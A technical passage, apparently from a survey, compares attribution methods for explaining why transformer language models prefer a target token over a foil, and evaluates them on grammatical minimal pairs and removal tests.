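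ALTI-Logit's word scores also don't add up to the logit. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) shows that, apart from constants, the logit equals the word scores plus the output of every feed-forward block at the predicting position. In the example with the squaring neuron, both words get 0 and the 4 logits are counted in the feed-forward output. Arras and colleagues extended the method to Llama models. They didn't adapt it to BERT, which normalises after each block instead of before it, as this would have required substantially redesigning the method.

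### Carrying each word's part through the layers

The problem with shares is that they reduce a vector to a single number. A more expensive alternative keeps the vectors themselves. At every position and in every layer, it stores one vector per input word, and these vectors add up to the hidden state:

state at position i = part from word 1 + part from word 2 + … + part from word n.

At the embedding layer, each position contains only its own word. The method then sends every part through the same blocks as the full state. In the example above, the parts (0, 4) and (4, 0) reach the output head separately, and "sister" gets all 4 logits.

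*DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) does this for BERT and RoBERTa classifiers. It holds the attention weights fixed and divides every part by the standard deviation of the full state. For each neuron, it multiplies every word's input by the slope of the straight line from the origin to the neuron's current point on the activation curve. In the squaring neuron, the line runs from (0, 0) to (2, 4) with slope 2, so "sister" gets 3 × 2 = 6 and "doctors" gets −1 × 2 = −2.

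A transformer also adds constant vectors, called biases, that don't come from any input word. DecompX divides each bias among the words, giving more to those whose parts have a larger absolute dot product with it. Finally, it passes the parts through the classification head, and the words' scores for a label add up to that label's logit.

When Modarressi and colleagues left out the last step, the classification head, and ranked words by the length of their final vectors, the scores did much worse in a test that masks the highest-ranked words. Leaving out the feed-forward blocks or the biases hurt the scores less. In one sentence pair labelled "entailment", older methods without the head highlighted the words "or bolted", which were evidence for "contradiction". The biases hardly affected the ranking, but they set the zero point, so they determined which words counted for or against a label.

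Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions*, use a different line. They take the tangent to the activation curve, which has the curve's own slope at the current input and usually misses the origin. The squaring neuron has a slope of 4 at an input of 2. "Sister" therefore gets 12 and "doctors" gets −4, and the tangent's intercept of −4 makes up the difference. Oh and Schuler collect all such intercepts and biases in a separate term that they don't assign to any word:

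z(token) = sum of the words' parts + leftover term.

Their formula includes the final normalisation, and the sum is exact because the tangent touches the curve at the current input. They therefore call the decomposition exact, although using the tangent is still a choice. With ReLU, an activation function that passes positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into 0, the tangent coincides with DecompX's line from the origin. With GELU, the two lines can slope in opposite directions. At an input of −1, DecompX's line has a slope of about 0.16 and the tangent about −0.08.

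Oh and Schuler use their decomposition to compute ΔLP, the drop in the next token's log-probability when they subtract one word's contribution from all the logits. This needs no second run of the model, but it differs from running the model without the word because the attention weights and slopes still reflect the full text. They computed ΔLP for OPT, a language model with about 125 million parameters, on news text and other genres. ΔLP correlated only weakly with attention weights and gradients. The words with high values were mainly those that often occur together with the predicted word, followed by words that were grammatically related to it or referred to the same person or thing.

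*DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) also fixes the attention weights, and in addition fixes each neuron's output. It divides this output among the words with a softmax over each word's contribution to the neuron's input. With inputs of 3 from "sister" and −1 from "doctors", the shares are 98.2% and 1.8%, so "sister" gets 3.93 and "doctors" gets 0.07. The four ways of treating this neuron compare as follows.

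| Method | "sister" | "doctors" | Not assigned to a word | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| DecompX | 6 | −2 | 0 | 4 |
| Oh and Schuler | 12 | −4 | −4 | 4 |
| DePass | 3.93 | 0.07 | 0 | 4 |

The softmax keeps the numbers small and distributes all the credit, but it also gives credit to words that didn't raise the neuron's output. "Doctors" lowered the output and still gets a small positive share. If the prompt contained ten more words that contributed zero to this neuron, they would together receive about a third of the credit, because e⁰ is 1. The paper proves that the parts add up exactly to the hidden state. But its formula for the logit omits the final normalisation, which its description of the model includes, so the scores match the real logit only after every part is divided by the same number.

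Hong and colleagues tested DePass on factual prompts such as "Audible.com is owned by" and on sentences where the model has to supply the name of the person who receives something. When they removed the tokens DePass scored highest, Llama 2 (13 billion parameters) lost more confidence in the correct answer than when they removed the tokens scored highest by gradient or attention methods. When they kept only each method's highest-scoring tokens, the methods performed about equally well, with attention scores slightly ahead.

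In another experiment they gave models false information along with a question. They trained a linear classifier to detect untruthful hidden states, used DePass to trace its output back to the input tokens, and masked the tokens responsible. For comparison they used TACS, which masks tokens whose own hidden states such a classifier classifies as untruthful. The two methods differ in much the same way as a decomposition and a position readout, but with a truthfulness score in place of a token's logit.

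| Model and dataset | No added information | False information | TACS masking | DePass masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, CounterFact | 57.5% | 10.2% | 25.7% | 43.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CounterFact | 60.6% | 3.3% | 16.0% | 59.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, CounterFact | 72.2% | 9.5% | 33.3% | 55.6% |
| Qwen2 7B, TruthfulQA | 77.2% | 47.3% | 68.4% | 64.9% |

DePass was more accurate than TACS in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. TACS was more accurate with both Qwen2 models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The result supports tracing a score back to its sources, though it concerns a truthfulness direction rather than the choice between two tokens.

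The parts do not have to correspond to input words. Hong and colleagues also split the states of Llama 3.1 8B at layer 15 into a component that identifies the language of the text and a remainder. They passed each through the later layers and the output head. For a question about the native language of the mathematician Thomas Stieltjes, the remainder gave tokens such as "Dutch" and "Holland" whether the prompt was in English, French or German. The language component gave words such as "nicht" and "keine" for the German prompt.

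Methods that carry vectors forward are practical for contrastive questions because a single run yields scores for every possible target and foil. Once we have each word's part of the final state, we can multiply it by the unembedding vector of any token to get that word's score for the token. However, these methods need more memory, because they store up to n vectors at each of the n positions in a text of n tokens.

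### Gradients and erasure

Gradient methods don't divide the logit. They measure how quickly it changes when the input changes slightly. Let d be the target's logit minus the foil's, and let g(i) be the gradient of d with respect to the embedding of word i, a vector that gives the rate of change for each entry. Yin and Neubig define two contrastive scores from it:

contrastive gradient norm = sum of the absolute values of the entries of g(i),

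contrastive gradient × input = g(i) · embedding of word i.

For a third score they set the word's embedding to zero and run the model again:

contrastive erasure = (target's logit − target's logit without word i) − (foil's logit − foil's logit without word i).

Rearranging the terms shows that a word's score is d for the full input minus d without that word. If d is 1 for the full prompt and −0.8 without "sister", then "sister" scores 1.8.

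The two gradient scores can differ greatly. With a gradient of (0.5, 1) and an embedding of (2, −1), the norm is 1.5 while gradient × input is 1 − 1 = 0. The norm is never negative, so it shows that a word matters to the choice but not which token the word favours. Yin and Neubig left it out of their study with human participants partly for this reason. The norm also has to be computed from the gradient of the target–foil difference. Subtracting the foil's gradient norm from the target's would give a different number, which could be zero even for a word that strongly affects the choice.

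Gradients account for changes in the attention weights and the normalisation, which the decompositions ignore. But they are accurate only for tiny changes, and neither gradient score has to add up to the logit difference. For the squaring neuron, gradient × input gives 12 and −4, which add up to 8 instead of 4. Oh and Schuler's method gives the same two scores if its leftover term is left out.

Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, treat several gradient scores as cases of one formula. Let J(i) be the matrix of rates at which each entry of the final normalised state changes with each entry of word i's embedding. For any chosen direction v in the space of final states,

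influence of word i = length of the vector vᵀJ(i).

If v is the target's unembedding vector, the result is the gradient norm of the target's logit (with the ordinary Euclidean length in place of the sum of absolute values). The paper calls this the Semantic Scope. Using u(target) − u(foil) as v would turn it into a contrastive gradient norm. The other two versions don't need a target. The Temperature Scope uses the direction of the final state itself, which measures a word's effect on how sharply the probabilities peak. The Fisher Scope uses the direction in which a small step changes the whole probability distribution most. This is the leading eigenvector of

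F = Wᵀ (diag(p) − p pᵀ) W,

where W is the unembedding matrix and p the vector of token probabilities.

There is a close connection between F and the logit difference. If only two tokens had any probability, p and 1 − p, the formula would reduce to

F = p(1 − p) × (u(target) − u(foil)) (u(target) − u(foil))ᵀ,

and its leading direction would be the difference between the two unembedding vectors. In that case the Fisher Scope is a contrastive gradient norm that finds its own foil. It also doesn't change when we add the same vector to every token's unembedding vector, whereas the Semantic Scope does.

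Liu and colleagues compared the scores on six models and two datasets: LAMBADA, where the last word of a passage depends on distant context, and a set of German–English translations. They replaced the highest-scoring 5, 10 and 20% of tokens with zero vectors and measured how far the log-probability of the correct token fell. In 10 of the 12 settings, the better of the Fisher and Temperature Scopes significantly outperformed the best older method, though most margins were small. On LAMBADA with Llama 3.2 1B, the average drop was 1.32 for both scopes and 1.28 for gradient × input, against 0.26 for random tokens. On translations with Gemma 3 4B, an older gradient method performed best.

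Even methods that aren't given a target do well on a test of the target's probability. Liu and colleagues infer that the input words that move the whole distribution are also the ones its likely tokens depend on. A method can therefore pass the test by finding generally important words, without separating the evidence for the target from the evidence for the foil, so passing doesn't show that it can answer contrastive questions.

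### Passing the logit back to the words

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards from the output. It treats the target's logit, or the logit difference, as an amount of "relevance" and divides it among the inputs of the last layer. It then divides each input's share among the inputs of the layer before, and so on down to the embeddings. The total relevance should stay the same through every layer, a requirement called conservation.

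The rules for simple operations are easy to state. In a linear layer, each input receives relevance in proportion to what it contributed to the output:

relevance of input i = (contribution of i / total output) × relevance of the output.

A tiny number added to the denominator prevents division by zero. A bias keeps the share of relevance that matches its contribution, and an activation function passes all its relevance to its single input. For the squaring neuron, all 4 logits pass from the output to the total input of 2, and the linear rule then gives "sister" 3/2 × 4 = 6 and "doctors" −1/2 × 4 = −2. DecompX gave the same result, so the backward and forward methods agree here. They would treat a bias differently, because DecompX distributes it among the words.

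Attention multiplies the attention weight by the value vector, and both depend on the input words. Earlier versions of LRP for transformers treat the weight as a constant and pass all the relevance to the value. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) gives half to each. If a weight of 0.5 and a value of 4 produce an output with a relevance of 2, the older rule gives 2 to the value, and AttnLRP gives 1 to the value and 1 to the weight. AttnLRP then passes the weight's share back through the softmax to the queries and keys, so a word that affects the output only by changing the attention weights can also receive relevance.

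The softmax has its own rule, which is equivalent to gradient × input for that one step:

relevance of score i = score i × (relevance of weight i − weight i × total relevance of all weights).

Suppose two positions have attention scores of 1 and −1, which softmax turns into weights of 0.88 and 0.12, and the first weight has all the relevance, 1. The first score gets 1 × (1 − 0.88) = 0.12. The second gets −1 × (0 − 0.12) = 0.12, which is reasonable because its low value increased the first position's weight. The remaining 0.76 goes to neither score. Achtibat and colleagues accept this loss and attribute it to a hidden bias, since softmax gives every position an equal weight even when all the scores are zero. They report that forcing the total relevance to stay the same can make the results numerically unstable.

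AttnLRP's word scores add up to the logit only when the share absorbed by the biases is included. Achtibat and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2, Mixtral and Flan-T5 and found it more faithful than the gradient, attention and perturbation methods they compared it with. AttnLRP also scores neurons while computing the word scores. They used these neuron scores to find neurons behind the answer "Arctic" to the prompt "Ice bears live in the", and changed the answer to "Desert" or "Candy Store" by switching neurons off and on.

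Arras and colleagues show how to compute both LRP and AttnLRP as a modified form of gradient × input, which takes little more compute than an ordinary gradient. As with a gradient, each backward pass explains only the logit or logit difference it started from, so each new foil requires another pass.

### Adding up and causing

An exact sum guarantees little, and the most exact of these constructions shows this most clearly. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025) freezes the attention weights, the normalisation divisors and the non-linear factors in the activation functions at their values for one prompt. The whole model then becomes a set of matrices, one per input token. Multiplying each matrix by its token's embedding and adding the results rebuilds the final vector with a relative error below 10⁻¹³, in models of up to 14 billion parameters. Ordinary gradients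 don't come close to rebuilding it.

Yet Golden's matrices are valid only for that exact prompt. If we replace "sister" with "sisters", the attention weights, divisors and slopes all change, and the old matrices no longer give the new output. Because the matrices describe only how the model's numbers combined for one input, they can't establish a causal claim about "sister", which concerns what would happen with a different input.

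As with the TDD scores, a correct total doesn't determine how to divide it. In the squaring neuron, "sister" gets 6, 12 or 3.93 of the same 4 logits, depending on whether we draw a line through the origin, draw a tangent or apply a softmax. Removing "sister" lowers the output by 4 and removing "doctors" raises it by 5, so the two effects are 4 and −5, which add up to −1 rather than 4. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) is about such disagreements between relevance scores and the effects of removing one input at a time.

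For a given prompt, the algebra determines how much each block, attention head or neuron adds directly to the difference between two logits, if we take the final normalisation's divisor as given. If a method is meant to divide the logit and its parts don't add up to the whole, something is missing or wrong. But a component's exact contribution may differ from the effect of removing it, because later layers can compensate for the loss (self-repair). Ferrando and colleagues note that their approach uses no causal interventions, and recommend it as a debugging tool alongside other methods. Finding out whether the choice of "writes" depends on "sister" requires changing that word and running the model again.

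## Tests against words known to decide the grammar

Researchers can use grammar to check an explanation without running the model on changed sentences. In "The sister of doctors writes", the verb must be singular because its subject, "sister", is singular, and no other word determines its number. If a model chooses correctly in nearly all such sentences, it must somehow be getting the verb's number from the subject. Scores that explain its choice of "writes" should therefore rank "sister" high.

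This argument partly meets Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to human judgement, because it rests on what the task requires and on the model's accuracy, not on what a reader finds convincing. But it supports only the claim that the evidence word matters. It leaves open how much the word matters, how it affects the prediction, and whether other words matter too. Abbasi and colleagues present agreement with the grammar as a test of both faithfulness and plausibility. It tests plausibility directly, but it tests faithfulness only as far as we can assume that the model relies on the marked word.

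### Minimal pairs and marked words

Most of these tests draw on *BLiMP* (2019), the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs. A minimal pair is two almost identical sentences, one acceptable and one not, such as "A sketch of lights doesn't appear" and "A sketch of lights don't appear". The benchmark has 67 paradigms, each a set of 1,000 pairs, grouped into 12 broader phenomena. A program generated the sentences from linguists' templates, and crowd workers checked the labels.

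To test explanations, researchers take the two differing words as target and foil, and use a rule to mark the evidence word, which decides which of the two is grammatical. Yin and Neubig wrote a rule for each of five phenomena, using spaCy, a program that analyses sentence structure, and NeuralCoref, which finds the words a pronoun refers to.

| Phenomenon | Example (target/foil) | Evidence word | Rule |
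|---|---|---|---|
| Anaphor agreement | Many teenagers were helping themselves/herself | teenagers | whatever the pronoun refers to |
| Determiner–noun agreement | Tracy praises those lucky guys/guy | those | the noun's determiner |
| Subject–verb agreement | A sketch of lights doesn't/don't appear | sketch | the verb's subject |
| Argument structure | Amanda was respected by some waitresses/picture | respected | the main verb |
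| Negative polarity | Even these trucks have often/ever slowed | even | the word "even" |

The last rule looks wrong. "Ever" is unacceptable here because the sentence has no negation or similar element to permit it, and deleting "even" wouldn't change that. Word scores can't identify this evidence because it is something missing from the sentence. Subject–verb agreement has a different problem. In sentences like "Many people have hidden away", "many" shows the plural as clearly as "people" does, but the rule counts only the subject as evidence. Ferrando and colleagues therefore left out two paradigms in which such sentences are common.

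*Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) also criticises BLiMP's templates for producing sentences that vary little in structure and have implausible meanings. The lack of variety is the more serious fault in a test of explanations, because a method can find the evidence word by position alone if that word nearly always stands in the same place.

### Scoring the match

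Abbasi and colleagues illustrate two of the metrics with the pair "Karla thinks/think about it", in which "Karla" is the evidence word. Suppose a method gives the following scores.

| Token | Evidence | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Karla | 1 | 0.3 |
| thinks | 0 | 0.1 |
| about | 0 | 0.5 |
| it | 0 | 0.1 |

The dot product multiplies the two columns row by row and adds up the results, which gives the total score of the evidence words:

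1 × 0.3 + 0 × 0.1 + 0 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.3.

Average precision uses only the ranking. Going down the list from the highest score, recall is the share of all evidence words found so far, and precision is the share of evidence words among the tokens seen so far. Then

average precision = sum over ranks k of (recall at k − recall at k − 1) × precision at k.

"About" comes first and "Karla" second. Recall rises from 0 to 1 at the second rank, where precision is 1/2, so the average precision is 0.5.

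Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average, over all sentences, of 1 divided by the rank of the highest-ranked evidence word. For "Karla" the reciprocal rank is also 1/2, and it always equals average precision when there is a single evidence word. With two evidence words at ranks 1 and 4, the reciprocal rank is 1, while average precision is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 2/4 = 0.75.

The dot product favours methods whose scores are never negative, such as the gradient norm, and for this reason Ferrando and colleagues report only MRR. The ranking metrics depend on the length of the text. If there is one evidence word among n tokens, a random ranking has an expected reciprocal rank of

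(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) / n,

which is 0.75 for two tokens, 0.52 for four and 0.26 for twelve. In one of Yin and Neubig's paradigms, where a prompt can be as short as "Jeffrey", random scores reach 0.85. An MRR of 0.8 can be excellent or worse than chance, depending on the sentences.

### Ordinary and contrastive scores

Yin and Neubig tested whether explanations find the evidence word more reliably when they compare the target with a foil. They used GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-Neo, a similar model with 2.7 billion. They conclude that contrastive scores match the evidence better overall. Averaging their MRR results over the 11 paradigms in their tables (their text mentions 12) shows the size of the difference.

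| Method | GPT-2, ordinary | GPT-2, contrastive | GPT-Neo, ordinary | GPT-Neo, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Gradient × input | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Erasure | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Random | 0.57 | – | 0.57 | – |

The contrastive version has a higher average than the ordinary version in all six comparisons, but most of the gains are small. Only contrastive erasure on GPT-Neo scores far above the random baseline. Contrastive gradient × input on GPT-Neo does no better than that baseline, and it scores lower than the ordinary version in 8 of the 11 paradigms.

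Yin and Neubig point out that, for most methods, contrastive scores gain more over non-contrastive ones when the evidence word is further from the target. In GPT-2, the contrastive version has the higher MRR with all three methods in the seven paradigms where the average distance is about two tokens or more. All ten of its losses come from the four paradigms where the evidence word usually comes directly before the target.

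Results on two of the determiner paradigms suggest why. When the determiner comes right before the noun, ordinary gradient × input reaches an MRR of 0.98 on GPT-2, and the contrastive version only 0.60. With an adjective in between, as in "those lucky guys", the ordinary score falls to 0.35, which is below chance, and the contrastive score to 0.48. The grammar is the same in both cases, so the 0.98 reflects the ordinary method's tendency to favour the last word before the prediction, which is the determiner only when there is no adjective.

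The dot products show that using a foil can also correct the sign of a word's score. In one subject–verb paradigm, ordinary erasure gives the subject an average score of −0.61 on GPT-2, as if the subject counted against the correct verb. Contrastive erasure gives it +0.58. Removing the subject probably moved the scores of both verbs in the same direction, and this shared change cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

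### Decompositions and longer sentences

Ferrando and colleagues ran the same kind of test on their two decompositions, Logit and ALTI-Logit. They used three sizes of GPT-2 (124 million to 1.5 billion parameters), OPT with 125 million, and BLOOM with 560 million and 1.1 billion. They tested on nine BLiMP paradigms and added two datasets with longer sentences. One has Wikipedia sentences in which other nouns differ in number from the subject. The other requires identifying an indirect object, as in "After Lee and Evelyn went to the lake, Lee gave a grape to", where the evidence for "Evelyn" is the earlier mention of the name.

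These are some of the MRR results for the smallest GPT-2. Distance is the average number of tokens between the evidence and the target.

| Test | Distance | ALTI-Logit | Logit | Erasure | Gradient norm | Gradient × input | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner, noun | 1.0 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| Determiner, adjective, noun | 2.1 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
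| Passive verb, person or thing | 3.3 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| "Even", "often" or "ever" | 3.2 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Subject, distracting noun, verb | 3.9 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| Indirect object | 14.9 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

The decompositions score best in most rows. Logit, which assumes that each state contains only its own word, does better when the evidence is close, while ALTI-Logit, which allows for mixing between words, does better when the subject is far from its verb. This is consistent with states picking up more from their neighbours over a longer stretch of text.

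Both decompositions do worse than chance on "even". Since "even" doesn't decide between "often" and "ever", a low rank for it may be correct, and the gradient norm's 0.79 may be the real error. The test can't settle this. (On the largest GPT-2, ALTI-Logit reaches 0.71 in this row, so even the low rank isn't a stable finding.)

Ferrando and colleagues also looked at cases in which the largest GPT-2 preferred the unacceptable word. According to ALTI-Logit, the evidence words added less to the logit difference in these cases. The researchers conclude that the model is much more likely to fail when these words contribute only marginally. This is partly expected, because the logit difference is a sum of contributions and is negative whenever the model errs, so the contributions must be smaller on average. But the sum doesn't determine which contributions shrink. A distracting noun could have favored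 the foil more strongly while the subject's contribution stayed the same.

The feed-forward blocks, whose output ALTI-Logit does not divide, also help produce agreement. Besides the neurons for singular and plural nouns, Ferrando and colleagues found one that favours singular verbs when the subject is singular. It does this in sentences from Wikipedia as well as in BLiMP's template sentences, so the effect isn't a product of the templates. An explanation can leave out this neuron and still get a perfect MRR, because MRR only requires it to rank the subject first.

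### A mistake in the answer key

On the Wikipedia sentences, ALTI-Logit had an average MRR of about 0.60 with the smallest GPT-2. Arras and colleagues found that much of the shortfall came from errors in the evidence labels. Ferrando and colleagues had marked the first subject in each sentence as the evidence, but that subject may belong to a different verb. In a sentence like "The critics say that the sister of the doctors writes", they would mark "critics" as the evidence for "writes", and an explanation that correctly picked "sister" would count as wrong.

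Arras and colleagues built a new benchmark of about 29,000 samples from the same source, using a parser to confirm that each marked noun is the verb's subject. On this benchmark, ALTI-Logit scores 0.81 with the same model. They explained the logit difference between the two verb forms and included only sentences the model got right. They compared ALTI-Logit with LRP, AttnLRP and two gradient methods by MRR.

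| Method | BERT base | BERT large | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | – | – | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| LRP | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| AttnLRP | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Gradient norm | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Gradient × input | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Random | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

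The best method depends on the model. ALTI-Logit does best on GPT-2 and AttnLRP does best on Llama, while the plain gradient norm is slightly ahead on the smaller BERT. Arras and colleagues can't explain the reversal, because the architectures share most components.

The special token that marks the beginning of the text can explain at most part of the gap. In Arras and colleagues' example heatmaps for Llama, ALTI-Logit gives this token a lot of credit. If the token ranked first and the subject second, the reciprocal rank would be only 0.5. But Arras and colleagues also count how often the subject is among the top two tokens, and a single token ranked above the subject wouldn't lower that figure. On the smaller Llama, the subject is in the top two in 69% of cases with ALTI-Logit and 88% with AttnLRP.

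Another of their metrics counts a token as correct if it is evidence and has a positive score, or if it isn't evidence and has a score of zero or below. Gradient × input gets about half the tokens right, roughly the same as random scores, and every other method does worse than random. Arras and colleagues conclude that the metric's assumption is wrong, and it does seem too strict. In "The sister of doctors writes", the word "of" may well help the model find the subject, and a positive score would then be accurate. So a positive score doesn't identify a word as the grammatical evidence, even for methods that rank the evidence first.

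### LogAt and the word "plural"

Abbasi and colleagues tested their position readouts on RoBERTa with sentences from *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues, 2023). The set has 4,276 examples from five BLiMP paradigms, split evenly between training and testing. One paradigm concerns pronouns, two concern determiners and two concern verbs, and all five test the choice between singular and plural. Because a masked model reads in both directions, the missing word can be a determiner that comes before its noun. In "Russell explored this mall", for example, "this" is correct rather than "these" because "mall" is singular.

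Abbasi and colleagues used pre-trained RoBERTa before and after fine-tuning it to choose the target over the foil. At each layer, they applied the output head to every word's state. They compared the results with those of three methods that estimate how much each word contributes to the state at the mask. One of these is Value Zeroing, which Mohebbi and colleagues introduced. It sets a word's value vectors to zero in one layer, leaves the attention weights unchanged, and measures how far the state at the mask moves.

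In the fine-tuned model, NormXLogit's scores had a higher dot product with the evidence than the other methods' scores at almost every layer. Part of this advantage comes from the embedding norms, which reach a dot product of 0.14 and an average precision of 0.35 on their own, even though a word's norm is the same in every sentence and for every target. LogAt, which leaves out the norm, matched the evidence better when Abbasi and colleagues computed it for the target than for the foil. In the higher layers, this match improved for the target and worsened for the foil.

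LogAt for the word "plural" gave the best result of any method, with a dot product of 0.28 and an average precision of 0.50 at layer 7, even though none of the sentences required that word. Two randomly chosen words showed no such effect.

Abbasi and colleagues attribute these results to context mixing, the exchange of information between positions. They suggest that more mixing from the evidence words can lead to a correct prediction and less mixing to an incorrect one, which would explain the curves for target and foil. They argue that mixing makes the evidence word's state increasingly similar to the word "plural", and that this effect arises because all five paradigms test number agreement.

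The first part of this explanation goes beyond the data. The target and foil scores come from the same states in the same sentences, so we can't tell from them what happens when there is less mixing. Testing that would require comparing sentences the model gets right with sentences it gets wrong, as Ferrando and colleagues did. The direction of the mixing is also a problem, because LogAt reads the state at "sister", not at the mask. In a masked model, information can also flow from the mask to "sister", so a rising score for "writes" at "sister" could be a copy of a prediction the model has already made elsewhere.

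Mohebbi and colleagues took the more direct approach of training classifiers to predict, from the state at the mask, whether the missing word should be singular or plural. The classifiers' performance improved from layer to layer in BERT. Across the layers, it correlated at about 0.65 with Value Zeroing's alignment with the evidence words, and at −0.96 or below with that of gradient × input. This is better evidence that number information reaches the mask than it is for Value Zeroing itself, since any measure that tends to increase with depth will correlate with performance that does the same. LogAt for the target would probably pass this test as well.

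A simpler explanation of LogAt's results is that the state at a noun encodes the noun's number. The state at "sister" encodes "singular", and the unembedding vector of "writes" is presumably more similar to that state than the vector of "write" is. The target would then score higher than the foil at "sister" even if no information moved from "sister" to the mask. This would also explain why "plural" succeeded, even though it was never a possible answer.

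The test also assumes that the model encodes number in partly the same way in nouns and verbs. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) points out that BERT may encode number differently in the two, and therefore analyses nouns, verbs and masked verbs separately. If the encodings had nothing in common, the number of "sister" wouldn't raise "writes" over "write" at that position. LogAt's higher alignment for the target suggests some overlap, at least in the fine-tuned RoBERTa.

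The "plural" result is also somewhat puzzling. If the state at a noun records the noun's number, "plural" should score high at "museums" and low at "mall". But the examples that Abbasi and colleagues print all have singular evidence, those of Mohebbi and colleagues are mostly plural, and the reported figures average over the whole set. Plural nouns may produce the entire effect. Or "plural" may resemble any noun whose number matters, in which case the score would identify words that have a grammatical number but not which number they have. Separate averages for singular and plural evidence, along with a score for the word "singular", would distinguish between these possibilities. The results for the two random words make it unlikely that nouns simply get higher logits for every token.

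Fine-tuning also complicates the results for target and foil. Mohebbi and colleagues fine-tuned their BERT models with a loss computed from only the target and foil logits, and accuracy rose from 96% to 99%. Since every example in the set depends on grammatical number, this training rewards the model for separating singular from plural along the directions that distinguish pairs like "this" and "these". The loss applies only at the mask, but all positions share the same layers, so the states at nouns can shift in the same direction without contributing any more to the prediction. The effect for "plural" doesn't depend on this training, since Abbasi and colleagues also found it in the pre-trained RoBERTa, where it was strongest in the top layers. This fits the view that the readout picks up something the model already encodes at nouns.

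### When several words could decide

BLiMP avoids most cases in which several words point to the same answer, but such cases are common in ordinary text. In a short biography of Ron Masak, for instance, "Ron", "actor" and "He" all come before a missing pronoun, and each suggests "his". A rule based on grammar can mark all three, but it can't show which of them a model uses.

In *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?*, Amirzadeh, Alishahi and Mohebbi (2024) had BERT and GPT-2 predict the last pronoun in Wikipedia biographies that contain two to six cues to its gender. They kept the cases in which the model chose the right gender and used Value Zeroing to measure how much each cue contributed to the state used for the prediction. BERT drew mainly on the first cue and GPT-2 on the last ones. The pattern stayed the same when they replaced the person's name with "he" or "she",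 so it depends on the cue's position, not on whether the cue is a name.

A cue can contribute to a state without the output head using that contribution, so Amirzadeh and colleagues ran a second test. They replaced a cue's value vector with the one from a version of the text about a person of the opposite gender, and measured how far the probability of the correct pronoun fell. The results agreed with the first test. The probability fell most in BERT when they changed the first cue, and in GPT-2 when they changed a later one. The exception was GPT-2 on texts whose only two cues were the first name and the last name, which rarely indicates gender. In those texts, the first name mattered more.

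A test against marked words would not reveal this difference between the models. An explanation gets a perfect MRR if it ranks any one of the marked words first. A method that always chose the last cue would therefore score perfectly on both models, even though that cue usually has little effect on BERT's choice.

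## Tests that remove or restore input words

We can learn which words a model relies on by removing some of them and running the model again. If an explanation ranks "sister" first among the reasons for "writes", removing "sister" should weaken that prediction more than removing a random word. Keeping only the top-ranked words should produce much the same prediction as the full prompt. Neither test needs an annotator, so both follow Jacovi and Goldberg's rule that measuring faithfulness should not involve human judgement.

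### What AOPC and sufficiency measure

AOPC is short for "area over the perturbation curve". To compute it, Abbasi and colleagues remove the K% of words that an explanation ranks highest and record how far the probability of the model's original label falls:

AOPC(K%) = average over all texts of [p(label, full text) − p(label, text without its top K%)].

They do this for several values of K and average the results. If a classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.95 for the full review and 0.75, 0.55 and 0.35 after removals at three values of K, the drops are 0.20, 0.40 and 0.60, and the average is 0.40. A higher average is better. For BERT and its relative DeBERTa, they replace each removed word with a mask token. Llama 2 has no mask token, so they delete the words instead.

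Sufficiency normally refers to the opposite test, which keeps only the top-ranked words and measures how much confidence the model loses, so a smaller loss is better. The survey *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) defines it this way and calls the removal test "comprehensiveness".

Feng and colleagues use both names differently in their tests of TDD. Their AOPC starts from a prompt in which a meaningless space token has replaced every word, and then restores the words in steps of 20%, most important first. Their sufficiency starts from the full prompt and removes the words in the same order. Both measure the target's share of the probability that target and foil have between them:

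share = e^z(target) / (e^z(target) + e^z(foil)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(logit difference)).

In the toy model, "writes" leads "write" by one logit, so its share is 73%. A share of 50% means that the two words are equally likely.

| Name and source | Top-ranked words | Quantity | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| AOPC, Abbasi and colleagues | removed | drop in the label's probability | higher |
| AOPC, Feng and colleagues | restored | target's share | higher |
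| Sufficiency, Feng and colleagues | removed | target's share | lower |
| Sufficiency, usual meaning | kept alone | loss of confidence | lower |

The AOPC of 0.341 for NormXLogit and the AOPC of 70.46% for TDD therefore come from different measures with the same name and can't be compared. Feng and colleagues' measure suits contrastive questions better because it depends only on the logit difference.

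### NormXLogit on classifiers

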